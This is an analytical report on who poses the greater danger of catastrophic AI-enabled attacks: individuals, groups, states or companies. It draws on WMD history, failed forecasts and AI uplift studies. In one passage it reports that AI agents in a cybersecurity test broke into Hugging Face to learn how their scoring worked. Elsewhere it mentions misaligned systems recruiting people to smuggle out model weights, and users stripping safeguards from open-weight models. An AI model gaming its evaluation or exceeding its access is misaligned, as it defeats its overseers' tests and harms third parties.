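# Catastrophic attacks using AI: whether states, companies or individuals are the greater danger

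## What a catastrophic AI-enabled attack is and who could carry one out

A catastrophic AI-enabled attack is a single deliberate event or coordinated operation in which people use artificial intelligence to cause mass deaths or comparable damage. The AI involved is mostly general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, which can write computer code, answer expert questions in biology and, when a developer sets them up as "agents", work through long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Researchers have published warnings about hostile uses at least since *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), and governments and AI companies now write rules with such attacks in mind. They disagree about who would carry one out. Some fear lone killers or small cults, because AI might give them abilities that only governments had before. Others fear governments, which already have the weapons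 and laboratories, or the few companies that build the most capable AI systems and get to use them first. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about what people mean by "misuse", "catastrophic" and "dangerous".

### Misuse, accidents and machines that act unasked

Misuse is harm that a person or organisation deliberately causes with an AI system. In an accident, nobody intends the harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, gives the example of an AI agent that runs a power grid and overloads a transmission line without knowing that the line needs maintenance. The paper uses "misalignment" only for a system that knowingly causes harm its developer did not intend.

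A case from July 2026 comes close to that. The evaluation organisation METR reported the following month that AI agents undergoing an OpenAI cybersecurity test had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to find out how the test's scoring worked. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models ...* (Nolan, 2026) covered the alarm the models caused. The break-in felt like an attack to the people affected, but it was not misuse because nobody had ordered it.

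Other harm is deliberate and may be terrible in total, but no single attack is a catastrophe. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 107 in 2021 and 233 in 2022, with 260 in the first half of 2023, according to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026). AI-assisted fraud is another example. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates the evidence for it as strong and the growth in misuse incidents as rapid.

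These categories overlap. Shah and colleagues themselves imagine a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it smuggle out its own files. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, puts AI with dangerous capabilities under a single heading, whether the harm comes through malicious people, misaligned systems or plain failure. Progress on one danger also doesn't reliably reduce the others. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) that an AI that faithfully does what its users want is safer in one respect but, for the same reason, a better tool for users who want to do harm. They think researchers could in principle find methods that avoid this trade-off, but that many current methods plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely.

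A definition can also settle part of the dispute in advance. Shah and colleagues define misuse as harm that a user causes against the developer's intent, so an attack ordered by the developer would not count. California's Senate Bill 53, reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), leaves out risks from lawful activity of the federal government. Both exclusions make sense for their purpose, since Shah and colleagues were planning defences against outsiders, and regulating the federal government is largely outside a state legislature's role. But anyone who uses either definition to ask who is most dangerous will have left out a possible attacker.

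### How many deaths make a catastrophe

The threshold for what counts as catastrophic varies. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 people being killed or seriously injured, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. New York's legislators first set the threshold in the RAISE Act at 100 or more people, then lowered it to more than 50, as the law firm Cooley explains in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). A California Assembly committee analysis, apparently of an earlier draft of Senate Bill 53, gives a figure of more than 100. The exact number is a drafting choice, and nobody has shown that an attack with 51 victims differs in any important way from one with 50.

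OpenAI uses two thresholds for harm. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal policy on dangerous capabilities, defines "severe harm" as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026 to explain how the company's practices fit the new laws, uses a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. OpenAI (2026) described the older policy as still the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

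Scholars of terrorism often set no numerical threshold for a catastrophic attack. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, which Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian wrote for CSIS, a Washington research institute, discusses "mass-casualty" attacks without specifying how many casualties that means. The most extreme definitions are based on the share of humanity affected. In *Existential Terrorism*, Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) use the term for attempts to cause human extinction or the global collapse of civilisation, and they point out that even a nuclear explosion in New York would fall short of either. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, consider only events that kill all or almost all humans.

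The same attack can count as a catastrophe under one of these definitions but not another. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. That attack would probably meet a threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, but not one of 50 deaths. The attacks of September 11, 2001, which killed nearly 3,000 people, meet both thresholds but were nowhere near existential. More attackers can reach a lower threshold, so a low one favours the view that individuals are the main worry, while a very high one favours the view that states are.

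### Three routes to mass harm

The first route is a biological or chemical weapon. A contagious pathogen spreads from person to person, so a small amount can infect many people, whereas a chemical agent harms only the people it reaches. AI can explain and troubleshoot laboratory work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by over 100 independent experts, cites a study in which one OpenAI model beat 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology procedures. Attackers would still have to obtain materials and do the physical work, and how difficult that is remains disputed.

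A cyberattack on essential services would shut down electricity, water, hospitals or payments, and most of the deaths would result from the loss of those services. Criminals and state-backed hackers already use AI systems to find flaws in software and write malicious code. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that such help could put attacks once limited to states within reach of terrorists.

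The most familiar route is to use conventional weapons, such as drones, vehicles and explosives, with AI software doing some of the steering, aiming or coordination. According to CSIS, guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026), a defence news site, urges AI companies to give conventional threats about the same weight as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. But to reach the higher thresholds, an attacker would need a great many weapons at once or a target that is itself hazardous.

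### The attackers

Critch and Tsimerman sort deliberate killing by whether the intent belongs to states, institutions, individuals or the AI itself. Human attackers need a finer division, because a man alone in a garage and an insurgent army are both "non-state actors", meaning individuals or groups outside any government, but have little else in common. This report therefore divides them into individuals, small groups, large non-state organisations, states and companies. They differ most obviously in how much money they have. Building a leading general-purpose AI system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so in practice only states and large companies can build their own, and everyone else has to rent, download or steal one.

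An individual has some savings, perhaps a profession, and access to the same AI as the rest of the public. Kallenborn and Ackerman reason that among eight billion people, at least a handful will want to exterminate humanity, out of despair, delusion or some private doctrine. The FBI now has a category, "nihilistic violent extremists", for people who hate society and want to bring it down. But a lone attacker has to supply every skill himself, and Kallenborn and Ackerman judge that an individual would find existential harm much harder to cause than several people acting together. Insiders have greater means, because they can use an employer's access for an attack the employer never ordered.

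A small group, from a few people to a few dozen, can pool its money and divide the work, but its members must all want the same thing. Kallenborn and Ackerman think few belief systems could unite a group behind destroying humanity, and they name three: the conviction that a corrupt world must perish to make way for a better one, an environmentalism that regards humanity as a disease, and a strict form of negative utilitarianism (the moral theory that puts the reduction of suffering first), from which someone might infer that a world without people would have no pain. They have found no violent group that openly professes the last of these. Groups also leak information, and each experiment gives the police another chance to notice.

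Large non-state organisations include insurgent armies, cartels and large cults. They have hundreds or thousands of members, a regular income and sometimes territory. Hezbollah has drones and precision-guided munitions, and Aum Shinrikyo had many scientists and engineers. Such organisations mostly use commercial or freely available AI. CSIS describes terrorist organisations in general as conservative about technology, because a failed weapon wastes scarce money and may expose the network. Most large organisations also have supporters they want to avoid killing. Analysts quoted in Semafor's *Experts warn of new terrorism threats from AI, drones* (2026) thought the global jihadi movement was too fractured to mount another operation as sophisticated as September 11, but they saw equal danger in the new technology.

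A state has tax revenue, armed forces, laboratories and spies, and it can develop AI, buy it or pressure a company into handing it over. Its traditional motives are security, territory and the survival of its rulers. It also has a lot to lose if other states retaliate, so some governments work through proxies, groups that they support while denying involvement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that governments often classify data on biological and chemical risks, particularly data on states' use of AI, so the public evidence covers amateurs and criminals better than states.

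The companies that matter most are AI developers, though a manufacturer of drones or synthetic DNA could matter too. A leading developer has money, rare expertise and exclusive access to its newest models before release, without the safeguards it applies for customers. The case against companies is weakest on motive, since mass death is bad for business. People who fear companies worry mainly that a few executives could use an AI far ahead of everyone else's to take power. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung take that possibility seriously, but they are writing about hypothetical systems that surpass humans at virtually every cognitive task, and their argument applies equally to a government that controls one.

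### What AI adds to an attacker's means

Uplift is how much AI increases an attacker's chance of success, or the harm they do, compared with what they could do without it. It doesn't measure how dangerous an attacker is, since a state with an old weapons programme may be extremely dangerous but gain little from a chatbot, while a novice may gain a lot and still be harmless. AI can raise the floor, by enabling less skilled people to do what only experts could do before, or raise the ceiling, by enabling experts to do more harm than anyone could before. Specialists still disagree about which effect is larger, and both are difficult to measure.

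Open-weight models partly determine who can get AI help with an attack, because anyone can download and run them without the developer's supervision. The developer cannot recall them, and users can remove the safeguards. By CSIS's count, Hugging Face was hosting 368,944 text-generation models on 26 May 2026. When people can use a model only through a company's own service, the company can at least refuse requests, close accounts and keep records.

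Records help with attribution, or establishing who carried out an attack. Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect punishment or failure. It depends heavily on attribution, because a threat to retaliate doesn't work if nobody knows whom to retaliate against. Others can threaten a government's capital city and economy, but they have no similar leverage over a man who expects to die in his own attack, so defenders must rely on making him expect to fail. States can also try to avoid retaliation. CSIS warns that AI may let them give militant groups deniable technical help, though it expects most of that help to go towards influence and disruption because states fear escalation.

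### Three questions inside one

"Who is more dangerous?" runs together three questions. One is who is likeliest to strike first. Another is who accounts for most of the expected harm, the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. The last is who could do the worst. Suppose that a country faces three possible attackers, with these invented figures for the coming year:

| Attacker | Chance of a successful attack | Deaths if it succeeds | Expected deaths |
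|---|---|---|---|
| A lone individual | 1 in 10 | 100 | 10 |
| A small cult | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| A hostile state | 1 in 100,000 | 50,000,000 | 500 |

The individual will probably attack first, the cult accounts for most of the expected deaths, and the state could do the most damage. People who agree on these estimates could still disagree about which is the greatest danger, depending on whether they rank by timing, expected deaths or the worst case. A police force might reasonably plan around the individual and a ministry of defence around the state.

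*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* divides the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism into how often attackers try, how often they succeed, and how severe the result is. On this analysis, AI help with planning raises the first two but has much less effect on severity, because the barriers to carrying out a very large attack remain.

The comparison is also most sensitive to the answer to the middle question. If the state's chance is 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100,000, its expected deaths rise to 5,000, five times the cult's. No one can tell those two probabilities apart by observation. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting temptation to infer future risks only from past experience, which it calls the Lucretius problem. Experience with weapons of mass destruction is at least long, and it includes several confident predictions that went wrong.

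## Who has used weapons of mass destruction, and what was feared

Governments have done almost all the killing with weapons of mass destruction (WMD), meaning nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological weapons. Non-state groups have tried repeatedly but killed very few people. The table lists the best-known cases, with a range where counts differ.

| Attacker | Weapon and occasion | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
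| Armies of the First World War | Poison gas, 1915–18 | About 90,000 to 100,000 |
| Japan | Plague and other diseases in China, 1930s and 1940s | Tens of thousands to several hundred thousand |
| United States | Atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, 1945 | About 110,000 to 210,000 by the end of that year |
| Iraq | Gas attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja, 1988 | About 3,200 to 5,000 |
| Syria | Sarin at Ghouta, near Damascus, 2013 | About 300 to 1,700 |
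| Rajneeshee sect | Salmonella in Oregon restaurants, 1984 | None; 751 people fell ill |
| Aum Shinrikyo | Sarin in Matsumoto, 1994 | 7 or 8 |
| Aum Shinrikyo | Sarin in the Tokyo subway, 1995 | 12 to 14 |
| Al-Qaeda in Iraq | Chlorine bombs, 2006–07 | Few or none from the chlorine itself |
| Islamic State | Mustard gas, 2015–17 | Very few confirmed |

Estimates of the death toll vary most for Japan's attacks. Its army spread disease in Chinese towns and later destroyed many of its records, and nobody can now separate the deaths it caused from those caused by ordinary wartime epidemics. At Ghouta, French intelligence could confirm 281 deaths from video, while the United States government put the figure at 1,429. United Nations inspectors established that the weapon was sarin, but they had no mandate to determine who had fired it. Western governments blamed the Syrian army, and the Syrian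 government denied it.

Even by the lowest counts, the states in the table killed more than 200,000 people. The non-state groups killed about 20 with the agents themselves, a ratio of roughly ten thousand to one. Most of the state deaths occurred in the two world wars, but if the count starts in 1946, the deaths at Halabja and Ghouta alone still keep the ratio above a hundred to one.

The groups failed at different things. The Rajneeshees, followers of an Indian guru who had settled in Oregon, wanted to keep their opponents away from a county election, so they only needed to make people ill. Al-Qaeda in Iraq wanted to kill with chlorine, but Charles Faddis, who led the CIA's operations against its bomb-makers, later said that people were dying from the blasts, not the gas. Al-Qaeda in Iraq's successor, Islamic State, had some 30,000 fighters and for a time taxed a population larger than New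 York City's. It made mustard gas, a blistering agent that European armies had used a century earlier, but only at low concentrations.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo put more money and scientific training into biological weapons than any other non-state group is known to have done. It began in the mid-1980s as a Tokyo yoga studio run by Shoko Asahara, a partly blind acupuncturist, and by 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan. One of its leaders estimated that it was worth about $1.5 billion. The money came from donations, course fees, restaurants, a computer business, extortion and illegal drugs. In *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Bleek traces the cult's decision to start an apocalypse, rather than survive one, to 1990, when it spent millions of dollars on a parliamentary election and won hardly any votes.

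Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, reconstructed the cult's weapons programmes with the help of former insiders, some of whom were on death row. The biological programme failed repeatedly. The cult produced an estimated 450 tonnes of a liquid that was supposed to contain botulinum toxin, one of the most potent poisons known, but mice that received it stayed healthy, and a member who slipped into a tank of it and nearly drowned showed no symptoms. In 1990 the leaders sprayed it from trucks anyway, near two American naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament and the Imperial Palace, and nobody noticed. In 1993 they tried anthrax, but they used a vaccine strain, which may have killed some birds and pets but caused no other casualties. Neighbours complained about the smell, and police collected samples but did not test them until after the subway attack.

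The programme had enough money but lacked the right kind of biologist. Its head had trained in veterinary medicine and done doctoral work in virology, but had little experience with bacteria. Growing bacteria depends heavily on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and can hardly pass on in writing. Richard Danzig contrasted this with chemistry, where a trained person can follow a recipe, according to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). Aum's chemists could also buy good equipment on the open market. They built a plant designed to make thousands of kilograms of sarin a year. In June 1994, cult members released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, near the lodgings of three judges who were about to rule on a land dispute. Seven people died within days, and an eighth died in 2008.

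The attackers faced much worse conditions in Tokyo. An accident had closed the plant in the summer of 1994, and by March 1995 the leaders had learned that police raids were imminent. They hurriedly made a small, impure batch and left it in packages on five trains converging on the government district, with only a crude means of release. The attack affected fifteen stations. Early counts gave 12 dead, Zanders gives 13 in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, and a fourteenth victim died in 2020. Counts of the injured differ more. The lowest is just under 3,800, of whom nearly 1,000 needed hospital care, while Zanders gives more than 5,500.

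The cult's haste, caused partly by the police, did much to keep the death toll low. Danzig judged Japanese law enforcement remarkably lax, but its occasional interventions badly damaged the weapons programmes. In 1990 officers arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, and the cult dismantled its weapons facilities because it thought a raid was beginning. The cult's hierarchy also harmed the programmes, because subordinates exaggerated their progress to please Asahara.

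People draw opposite lessons from this history. Bleek thinks that solving one problem would not have made the cult's biological attacks succeed: if it had obtained dangerous bacteria, it would probably have failed to grow them, and if it had grown them, its members would have infected themselves and few others. That is evidence that the task is hard. But Bleek also attributes much of the failure to bungling, which a later group might avoid, and he points out that the cult kept trying after every setback. Asahara himself came to suspect that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

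### Three forecasts

After the September 11 attacks, many American officials and scholars expected terrorists to use a nuclear weapon next. Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist who had served in the Pentagon, wrote in a 2004 book that a nuclear terrorist attack within ten years was more likely than not unless governments did much more to prevent one. He later recalled the forecast as covering an attack anywhere in the world, but his critic John Mueller quotes him as predicting one "on America". No nuclear terrorist attack happened anywhere in those ten years.

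In *Nuclear Terrorism*, Allison (2018) acknowledged losing several bets, in which he had staked $51 against $49 on a nuclear terrorist attack, but he did not concede that his estimate was wrong. He compared it to a coin weighted to land heads 51% of the time. A single tails is very weak evidence about such a coin, and it would take a lifetime of decades without an attack to refute him. He then put the odds of an attack before the end of 2024 at 51% or higher, and again none occurred.

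Allison's statistics are correct but incomplete. If the chance of an attack really were 51% per decade, the probability of two decades without one would be 0.49 × 0.49, or 24%, which is unremarkable. The probability of no attack would not drop below 3% until the fifth decade. But two decades without an attack can still make the 51% estimate less credible without refuting it. Someone who in 2004 gave equal weight to Allison's 51% and a sceptic's 5% per decade should now be about 79% confident in the sceptic's figure (0.90 divided by the sum of 0.90 and 0.24), because at 5% per decade the chance of two decades without an attack is 90%.

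Another defence is that the forecast was conditional and governments acted on it. Allison lists the removal of all weapons-usable nuclear material from more than a dozen countries, the closure or conversion of over 50 research reactors, and the campaign that destroyed most of al-Qaeda's leadership. These measures may well have lowered the risk, but this defence doesn't work for the second forecast, because Allison already knew about all of them when he made it.

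Richard Lugar, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, sent questions to 132 specialists for *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (2005) and received 85 replies. He warned that the survey was not a scientific poll.

| Attack somewhere in the world | Median estimate, 5 years | Median estimate, 10 years | Average estimate, 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
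| Nuclear explosion | 10% | 20% | 29.2% |
| Major biological attack by terrorists | 10% | 20% | 32.6% |
| Major chemical attack by terrorists | 15% | 15% | 30.5% |
| Radiological ("dirty") bomb affecting much of a city | 25% | 40% | 39.8% |

Ten years later, none of the four had clearly happened. Al-Qaeda in Iraq's chlorine bombs came closest, but the explosives caused the deaths, not the chlorine. This doesn't discredit most of the individual estimates, since an event with a 20% chance usually doesn't occur. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2009) missed this when it suggested, four years on, that 2010 would have to be very gruesome for the five-year estimates to be valid. Lugar's combined figures are more doubtful. He put the chance of a WMD attack at up to 50% over five years and up to 70% over ten, just after explaining that the separate risks can't simply be compounded because they are not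 independent. Yet compounding the medians gives 48% and 67%, very close to his figures. If the four risks tend to rise and fall together, the combined estimate should have been lower.

The survey was also wrong about who would attack. Of the 85 respondents, 79% thought a nuclear attack within ten years would more likely come from terrorists than from a government. The questions about chemical and biological weapons covered only terrorists. Most governments not allied with Syria attribute the decade's deadliest chemical attack, at Ghouta in 2013, to the Syrian government.

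In December 2008, *World at Risk*, a report that Congress had ordered from the Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism, forecast that unless the world acted decisively, terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013. It considered a biological weapon more likely than a nuclear one. The Cato Institute's *Predicting Alarmism* objected that the report, at over 100 pages, never explained how the commissioners had reached this estimate. The forecast drew more attention than the report's 15 recommendations, according to the Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission Issues Findings*.

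By the deadline, terrorists had carried out no mass-casualty attack with a biological or nuclear weapon. In 2013 someone posted letters containing ricin, a plant poison, to President Obama and others, but the letters killed nobody. Whether such letters would fulfil the forecast depends on how broadly WMD is defined. That same year, American prosecutors charged the surviving Boston Marathon bomber with using a WMD, because the federal statute covers ordinary bombs.

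The three forecasts were also not independent of one another. Allison answered Lugar's survey, and *The Clock Is Ticking*, the commission's progress report, lists him as a commissioner.

### Mueller's scepticism and the reply to it

Mueller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, thinks this was a pattern of alarmism. His *The 9/11 Anniversary* (2016) collects fifteen years of warnings that came to nothing. In 2002 intelligence officials told reporters that between 2,000 and 5,000 trained al-Qaeda operatives were in the United States, but within a few years the FBI had concluded that there were almost none. Evidence found in 2001 indicated that al-Qaeda's entire WMD budget was $2,000 to $4,000. Mueller considers the group a fringe of a fringe that "got tragically lucky once", and thinks September 11 was an aberration that officials mistook for the start of a trend.

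In *A Response to Nuclear Terrorism Skeptics*, Allison (2009) describes and disputes Mueller's more technical argument about nuclear weapons. Mueller counts 20 steps that an atomic terrorist would have to complete and concludes that the odds of success are worse than one in a million, which is roughly what an even chance at each step gives. Allison objects that some steps would already be complete before the attempt began and that others are unnecessary. With five fewer steps, the odds become one in 33,000. With all 20 steps but a 70% chance at each, they become about one in 1,250. The method produces a precise-looking number from inputs that nobody has measured. That number is also the chance per attempt, so the overall risk depends on how many attempts are made.

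The usual reply to Mueller, that the absence of a rare event over twenty years proves little, is correct only if the event's annual probability is low. If the chance of nuclear terrorism were 1% a year, there would be an 82% chance of 20 years without an attack, but also about a 40% chance of an attack in the next 50 years. The physicist Richard Garwin told Congress in 2007 that he put the chance of a nuclear explosion at 20% a year, counting both American and European cities. Had he been right, the chance of no such explosion in the 19 years since would have been only 1.4%. The record is therefore strong evidence against the most alarming estimates, but hardly any evidence against the view that the danger is small but real.

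Allison also answers that the difference between 1% and 20% is relatively insignificant when the consequences are so terrible. That may be reason enough to guard uranium, which costs little compared with losing a city. But it doesn't help us decide which of several terrible dangers is the greatest, because they differ mostly in probability.

### From failed groups to individuals with AI

One argument against worrying about individuals who have AI draws on the same history. The argument is that richer and better-staffed groups tried to kill on a large scale with these weapons and failed, that nothing relevant has changed since, and that individuals, who have fewer resources, will therefore fail too.

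The opening premise is true, but it rests on few cases. Bleek knows of only two non-state efforts to manufacture biological agents and spread them through the air. Suppose we count generously and find five serious programmes of any kind, all of which fell short of mass killing. Even if each had a 45% chance of success, all five would fail about one time in twenty. So the record can rule out the idea that a rich group usually succeeds, but it can't show that success is nearly impossible. The failures also had different causes. Aum lacked a bacteriologist and ran out of time, while Islamic State was trying to make mustard gas during a war it was losing.

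The inference from groups to individuals is weaker than it looks, because it assumes that success depends on money and numbers, and Aum had plenty of both. If Aum lacked a particular skill, one person who has that skill may do better than a wealthy organisation that doesn't. The FBI's conclusion that a single government scientist sent the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, fits that explanation. An individual also has no subordinates to deceive him. But he can't divide the work, so a weapon that needs several different skills is a poor choice for someone working alone.

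The sceptical argument depends mostly on the claim that nothing relevant has changed. Peter Bergen, a journalist and historian of al-Qaeda, rejected that claim in September 2026. He accepts much of Mueller's scepticism about the past, agreeing that terrorists never managed more than crude, mostly ineffective weapons and that fear of something worse helped to take the United States into Iraq. But he thinks AI and synthetic biology may now lower the barriers that stopped them. The fear seems to him more than political hype this time because the leaders of the AI industry are raising the alarm, whereas previously politicians did.

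That is a poor reason, because specialists as well as politicians raised the earlier alarm. Garwin helped to design the hydrogen bomb, Allison had spent years on nuclear security, and Lugar chose his respondents for their specialist knowledge. Their expertise did not make the forecasts accurate. AI executives have an advantage that these people lacked, since they can test unreleased models. A warning that invites regulation is partly against their own interest, but it also lets them tell investors and governments how powerful their products are. And although they may know what a model can explain, they have no special knowledge of what a terrorist will attempt.

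Bergen's other evidence is better, though mixed. Scientists at Stanford University announced in August 2026 that an AI program had designed 16 new viruses, which they then made. These viruses attack bacteria, and the work needed skilled people and a special laboratory. Former members of the Nigerian militant group Boko Haram told the researcher Antonia Juelich that the group had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives, but none of this involved WMD. Bergen himself stresses that terrorists stick to simple methods. For example, the gunman who killed 49 people at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando in 2016 used ordinary firearms and had no training from any terrorist group. Overall, the evidence suggests that the barriers have changed for competent scientists. Whether they have changed for amateurs has to be judged from trials of AI assistance.

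### AI beside the earlier weapons

Whether the historical record still applies depends on whether AI removes the barriers that kept earlier weapons out of reach. A nuclear weapon requires highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which only large and expensive plants can produce. Experts whom Allison cites believe that a capable group could build a crude device once it had the material, so the material is the main barrier. AI cannot supply it, though a model might help someone plan a theft or understand a design. The historical record therefore still mostly applies to nuclear weapons.

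AI also has a scarce ingredient, the huge numbers of specialised chips needed to train the leading models, but people can use a trained model without having to acquire those chips. AI's help is most relevant to attackers who lack knowledge but can buy everything else, which fairly describes Aum's biologists. Much of the knowledge they lacked was tacit, however, so it is unclear how much of it AI could convey on a screen.

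Enrichment plants and reactors are hard to hide from satellites and inspectors, and so are large data centres, with their power lines and cooling equipment. It is much harder to tell what the computers inside are doing. From above, a data centre training a model for medical research looks the same as one training a model for sabotage. Adapting an existing model to a new purpose takes far less equipment, so it is easier to hide. Biological weapons have always posed a similar problem, because the same laboratory can make a vaccine or a weapon. Visible signs of production also help only if someone investigates them. The police missed Aum's anthrax factory despite its telltale smell.

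The sharpest difference between nuclear weapons and AI models is how easily they can be copied. Every additional atomic bomb needs more uranium, and a country that gives one away has one fewer. An AI model is a set of files, and the thousandth copy costs almost nothing. Matthew Bunn, a Harvard specialist in nuclear security, testified in 2008 that nearly all the stolen uranium and plutonium that authorities had seized was material nobody had missed. The cause was poor bookkeeping, which can be corrected. But when someone copies a model, the original stays where it was, so nothing goes missing. Governments have also removed uranium from badly guarded reactors in more than a dozen countries, whereas no one can recall an open-weight model.

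Sarin, mustard gas, chlorine, botulinum toxin and anthrax do not normally spread from person to person, so attackers needed large quantities and a good means of dispersal. Even Aum's 450 tonnes of liquid proved useless. None of the non-state attacks in the table tested a pathogen that could cause a pandemic, although Asahara took 16 doctors and nurses to Zaire in 1993 in the hope of bringing back Ebola. The reassuring record of failures with other agents is therefore little guide to this kind of attack, or to how bad a successful one would be. This does not mean that AI makes such an attack feasible. Cyberattacks are somewhat similar, because malicious software can also copy itself from machine to machine.

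The last difference is in treaties, which had very mixed results with the earlier weapons. In the early 1960s President Kennedy feared a world of 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. Allison credits that warning with prompting the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which inspectors measure and account for nuclear material. He counted only eight and a half nuclear powers in 2009, with North Korea as the half. The chemical weapons treaty also has inspectors, and the United States finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2023. The biological weapons treaty has none, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons programme after signing it. An AI agreement could borrow from the nuclear treaty as long as advanced training needs chips and buildings that inspectors can count. Checking what people do with a finished model would be more like checking for biological weapons. All these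 treaties bind governments, and they restrain terrorists only because governments keep the dangerous materials locked up. Governments can't control who has a capable AI model once it is free to download.

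## How much AI helps an attacker

Uplift is how much AI improves an attacker's prospects. If an attacker would succeed with probability *p*₀ without AI and *p*₁ with it, the absolute uplift is *p*₁ − *p*₀ and the relative uplift is *p*₁ ÷ *p*₀. A large relative uplift can be a small absolute one. An increase from one in a million to one in 10,000 is a hundredfold gain but adds less than a hundredth of a percentage point, far less than the full point added by doubling the probability from 1% to 2%. If AI also changes the number of people a successful attack would kill, from *h*₀ to *h*₁, expected deaths rise by *p*₁*h*₁ − *p*₀*h*₀.

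These figures depend on what "without AI" means. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework compares a model's help in biology with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which recruited 527 "red teams" of non-experts to test an unreleased model, uses present-day internet access as its baseline. If evaluators always compare a new model with whatever is already public, ten successive models could each show a small uplift even though their combined uplift was large.

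### The floor and the ceiling

*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) made an early distinction between AI that raises the floor and AI that raises the ceiling. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, mainly lower the barriers to misuse, because they can explain science to non-experts and guide them through laboratory work. Biological design tools, which learn from protein or genetic sequences rather than ordinary text, help skilled people design new biological molecules. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years.

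AI that helps unskilled attackers benefits individuals more than states, because a state weapons programme already employs people who know what a chatbot could tell it. Individuals are also far more numerous. If 1,000 unskilled people each attempted an attack, and AI raised each person's chance of success from one in a million to one in 10,000, it would add about 0.1 expected successful attacks. Raising the chances of ten expert teams from 1% to 2% would add about the same number, even though the novices' chances rose 100-fold and the experts' only doubled. The danger from helping novices therefore depends heavily on how many of them would attempt an attack, and nobody has a good count.

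AI that could help design weapons more harmful than existing ones would be most useful to states and other expert teams. Turning a design into a working weapon means building and testing many versions that fail, which takes laboratories, staff and time. A state that can already make known weapons has little room to improve its chance of success, so AI would mostly increase how much harm it could do.

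Sandbrink did not expect the two risks to stay separate. He warned that if language models learn to operate design tools for users, they could increase the greatest harm an attacker can cause and also make that capability widely accessible. Whether that happens depends partly on safeguards. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in October 2026 that removing dangerous data before training was an effective safeguard for open-weight protein models, but that users might undo it with further training.

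### An attack as a chain of stages

An attacker has to plan the attack, acquire materials and equipment, produce a working weapon and deliver it to the victims. If any stage fails, the whole attack fails. The table gives invented chances of success at each stage of one attempt, assuming the attacker has completed the earlier stages.

| | Planning | Acquisition | Production | Delivery | All four |
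|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 80% | 50% | 5% | 50% | 1% |
| AI makes planning certain to succeed | 100% | 50% | 5% | 50% | 1.25% |
| AI also helps with production | 100% | 50% | 20% | 50% | 5% |

A flawless plan barely helps this attacker, who was already fairly good at planning, but help with production multiplies the overall chance of success by four. In general, if an attacker has chance *q* of succeeding at one stage, even perfect help with that stage multiplies the overall chance by at most 1 ÷ *q*. So a model can score very well on a test of attack planning and still add almost nothing to the danger, if the attacker could already plan well.

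Like Mueller's calculation about nuclear terrorism, this one relies on inputs that nobody has measured. It also treats the stages as fixed. An attacker with good advice might choose a weapon with fewer difficult steps, in which case better planning would also improve all the later figures.

Repeated attempts matter even more. Someone with a 5% chance of succeeding at production on each attempt, who could try ten times, would have about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once if the attempts were independent. AI that only made each attempt quicker could therefore help an attacker more than AI that slightly improved the odds. An attacker can keep failing only until they run out of money or attract the police, but Aum Shinrikyo was able to continue through years of failure.

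### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best direct evidence on production comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant hands-on laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen dangerous biology questions. Over eight weeks the participants attempted five tasks that together modelled building a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory, but nobody told them which materials to use or how to proceed.

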